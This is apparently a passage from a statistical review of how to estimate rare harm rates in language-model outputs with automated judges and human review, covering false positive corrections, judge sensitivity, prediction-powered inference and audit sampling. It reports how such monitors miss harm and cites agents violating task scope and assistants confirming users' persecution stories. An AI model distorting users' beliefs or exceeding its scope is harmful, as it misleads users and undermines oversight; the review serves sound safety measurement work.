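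The results depend heavily on which of those two false positive rates is used. The judge flagged between 9.3% and 49.2% of the unsettled runs, depending on the model. With a false positive rate of 34.6%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be negative for six of the eight models. Even with 9.5%, it is slightly below zero for the model with the fewest flags, and Caldwell and colleagues set it to zero. Violations were common in this benchmark. If harm were rare, a much smaller difference between the false positive rates would have the same effect.

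### A judge that flags nothing

The correction also fails if the judge has no sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. When the reported rate is zero, the correction's numerator is $-f$, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

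The language model behind the gate had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and 113 of those conversations were scored under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

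Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If people have shown that the judge catches at least 20% of harmful outputs, and it flags none of 10,000 outputs, the true rate is at most about $3/(0.2\times10{,}000)$, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The defects in this study were common and the conversations came from a test generator, so its figures are weak evidence about rare harm. The study still gives developers good reason to test the sensitivity of the whole system that produces the reported rate, not just the language model inside it.

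### Confidence bounds that include the judge's errors

Other work builds the uncertainty about the judge into a pass-or-fail test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, ask whether a model's failure rate is below a limit $d$. They estimate $r$ and $f$ from a small human-labelled set and calculate the flagged rate of a model exactly at the limit, $\alpha'=f+(r-f)d$. The model passes if the judge flags less than

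$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{d^2\,r(1-r)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-d)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judged outputs and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a model at the limit. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few human labels.

In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, when the judge was good, this test passed more safe models than a test using human labels alone. Experiments on toxic comments and Alpaca-7B's responses gave similar results. A version that knew $r$ and $f$ exactly did much better than any practical method, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from estimating $r$ and $f$.

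The number of human labels needed becomes prohibitive at low limits. With a limit of $10^{-4}$ and the example judge, even a completely harmless model would need about 330,000 human-labelled harmless outputs to have a 50% chance of passing. If people labelled random outputs from that model instead, 30,000 would be enough. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. Their theorem allows the error rate to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels of each kind, so it gives little protection when people have found only a few harmful outputs.

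Lee and colleagues' interval avoids the common mistake of treating $f$ as exactly zero when a judge raises no false alarms on, for example, 1,000 harmless outputs. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimate of the judge's accuracy, so some uncertainty about $f$ remains. For a judge with 90% sensitivity, this uncertainty alone makes the interval extend about 0.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is 200 times a harm probability of $10^{-5}$.

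In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias to reduce noise. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges calculated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they fitted separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

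The restriction could make the method miss rare harm. After 1,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, the 75% range for $f$ would start at about $1.3\times10^{-4}$ if it excludes equal tails. Suppose the judge is almost perfect, flagging one output in 100,000, and every flagged output is harmful. The method must assume at least 13 false alarms per 100,000, so it would attribute every flag to error and estimate the harm probability as zero.

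### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's labels without estimating $r$ and $f$. The judge labels all $N$ outputs, people label a random $m$ of them, and the average difference between the human label $h$ and the judge's label on those $m$ corrects the total:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J(x_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\,[h(x_j)-J(x_j)].$$

This has the same form as a doubly robust estimate, with the judge in place of the critic and the chance of human review in place of the old policy's probabilities. Because the evaluator chooses which outputs get reviewed, the weights are exact, and the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that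 a useless judge adds little noise. The human-labelled outputs must be a random sample, and the method can do worse than using human labels alone when there are very few labels.

How many human labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. When people label only a small part of the data, each human label combined with the judge's labels is worth about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels used alone. For the example judge, that is 5.2 at a true rate of 1%, 1.7 at 0.1%, and 1.008 at $10^{-5}$. At the lowest rate, prediction-powered inference therefore removes the hundredfold bias but saves less than 1% of the human labels. Like the critic's correction in the doubly robust estimate, it does not make harmful outputs any more common among those that people label.

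The correction is needed even when the judge and humans agree on nearly every output. At a true rate of $10^{-5}$, the example judge agrees with people on 99.9% of outputs, which is less than the 99.999% agreement of a judge that never flags anything. Arawjo found a related problem in simulated comparisons of ratings on a five-point scale. For several standard agreement measures, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect".

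*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested random human review with judges that shared a bias, made strongly correlated mistakes, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. The confidence intervals remained valid in every test because the outputs for review were selected at random. The judges' accuracy affected only the number of human labels needed.

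### Choosing which outputs people review

Random review wastes most of the labels when harm is rare. An evaluator can instead give each output $x_i$ a known probability $\pi_i$ of human review, higher where the critic predicts more harm, and count each harmful output found $1/\pi_i$ times:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i\text{ reviewed}}\frac{h(x_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

This is importance sampling applied to choosing which outputs people review. The estimate is right on average if every output has some chance of review. The best review probabilities are proportional to the square root of each output's chance of harm, as in the earlier calculation for tilting the start of a response.

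Suppose a million responses contain 100 harmful ones, and a critic gives high scores to 10,000 responses that include 90 of them. Reviewers can read 20,000 responses. They read all the high-scoring ones and a random 10,000 of the other 990,000, counting each harmful response found in that random sample as 99. The estimated total number of harmful responses then has a relative standard error of about 31%. A simple random sample of all the responses would need about 93,000 human labels for the same precision.

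However, in nine out of ten such audits, the reviewers find none of the ten harmful responses that the critic missed, and the estimate is about 10% too low. If the critic had caught only 10 of the 100, the reviewers would still find none of the other 90 in four out of ten audits, and the estimate would then be a tenth of the true rate. A clean sample of 10,000 responses from the low-scoring group cannot rule this out, because it is consistent with nearly 300 harmful responses in that group.

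The *ScopeBench* audit has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Caldwell and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% because an expert found 36 violations among 50 sampled runs that the judge had flagged and none among 50 that it had not. But the judge left about 73% of all the unsettled runs unflagged, and finding no violations in 50 of these only limits their violation rate to about 6%. The sensitivity could therefore be as low as about 82%.

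Pinterest uses this kind of selection every day, with a language model doing most of the labelling and people checking a random subsample. An item is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from the company's safety models, and a small constant gives every item some chance of selection. Over a year, using the risk score made three kinds of violation 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Dobi and colleagues keep the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the violations were.

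They also ran a simulation with a true rate of about 0.5% and 10,000 labels per sample. Using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. When the score became less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size did not fall even though violations became less than half as common in the sample, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

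The company normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias becomes as large as the changes the company wants to detect. For the example judge, the company would apply the correction whenever the true rate is below about 1%.

### When the human labels are wrong

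Human reviewers also have false positives. Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers' answers with expert-checked ones for one policy. A single trained reviewer's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than the best language model's, so it was at least 2.7%. The test set probably contained many difficult cases, which would raise the rate, but even a hundredth of that rate would exceed a harm probability of $10^{-5}$.

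*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when an evaluator treats such labels as the truth, the estimated $r$ and $f$ describe how well the judge agrees with the reviewer. Errors in the labels then carry over into the corrected rate. The paper gives a further correction for known human error rates, which assumes that people and judges make their mistakes independently.

That assumption looks doubtful for borderline cases. In *ScopeBench*'s earlier set of 100 runs, the judge raised nine false alarms, and in eight of them one or two of the five human labellers had also flagged the run. Experts also disagree about what counts as harm. When OpenAI had clinicians assess ChatGPT's responses to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Having several people review each flagged output can reduce careless mistakes, but it cannot settle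 a disagreement about how to define harm.

### Rates published from deployment

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a persecution story. It appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

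Sampling error is negligible here. At a rate of exactly one in 1,000, there would be 1,500 severe conversations, giving a relative error of about 2.6%. False positives could matter far more, since a false positive rate of 0.05% would account for half of that rate. "Fewer than one in 1,000" would still hold as an upper limit despite false positives, but it might not if the ratings missed severe cases. If they caught only half of those cases and produced no false positives, the true rate would be twice the measured one. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

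OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe what users wrote, not how often the model responded badly. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. It compares detecting these messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the true rate is 0.01%, even a system that catches every genuine case can wrongly flag at most 0.01% of the other messages if half of its flags are to be correct.
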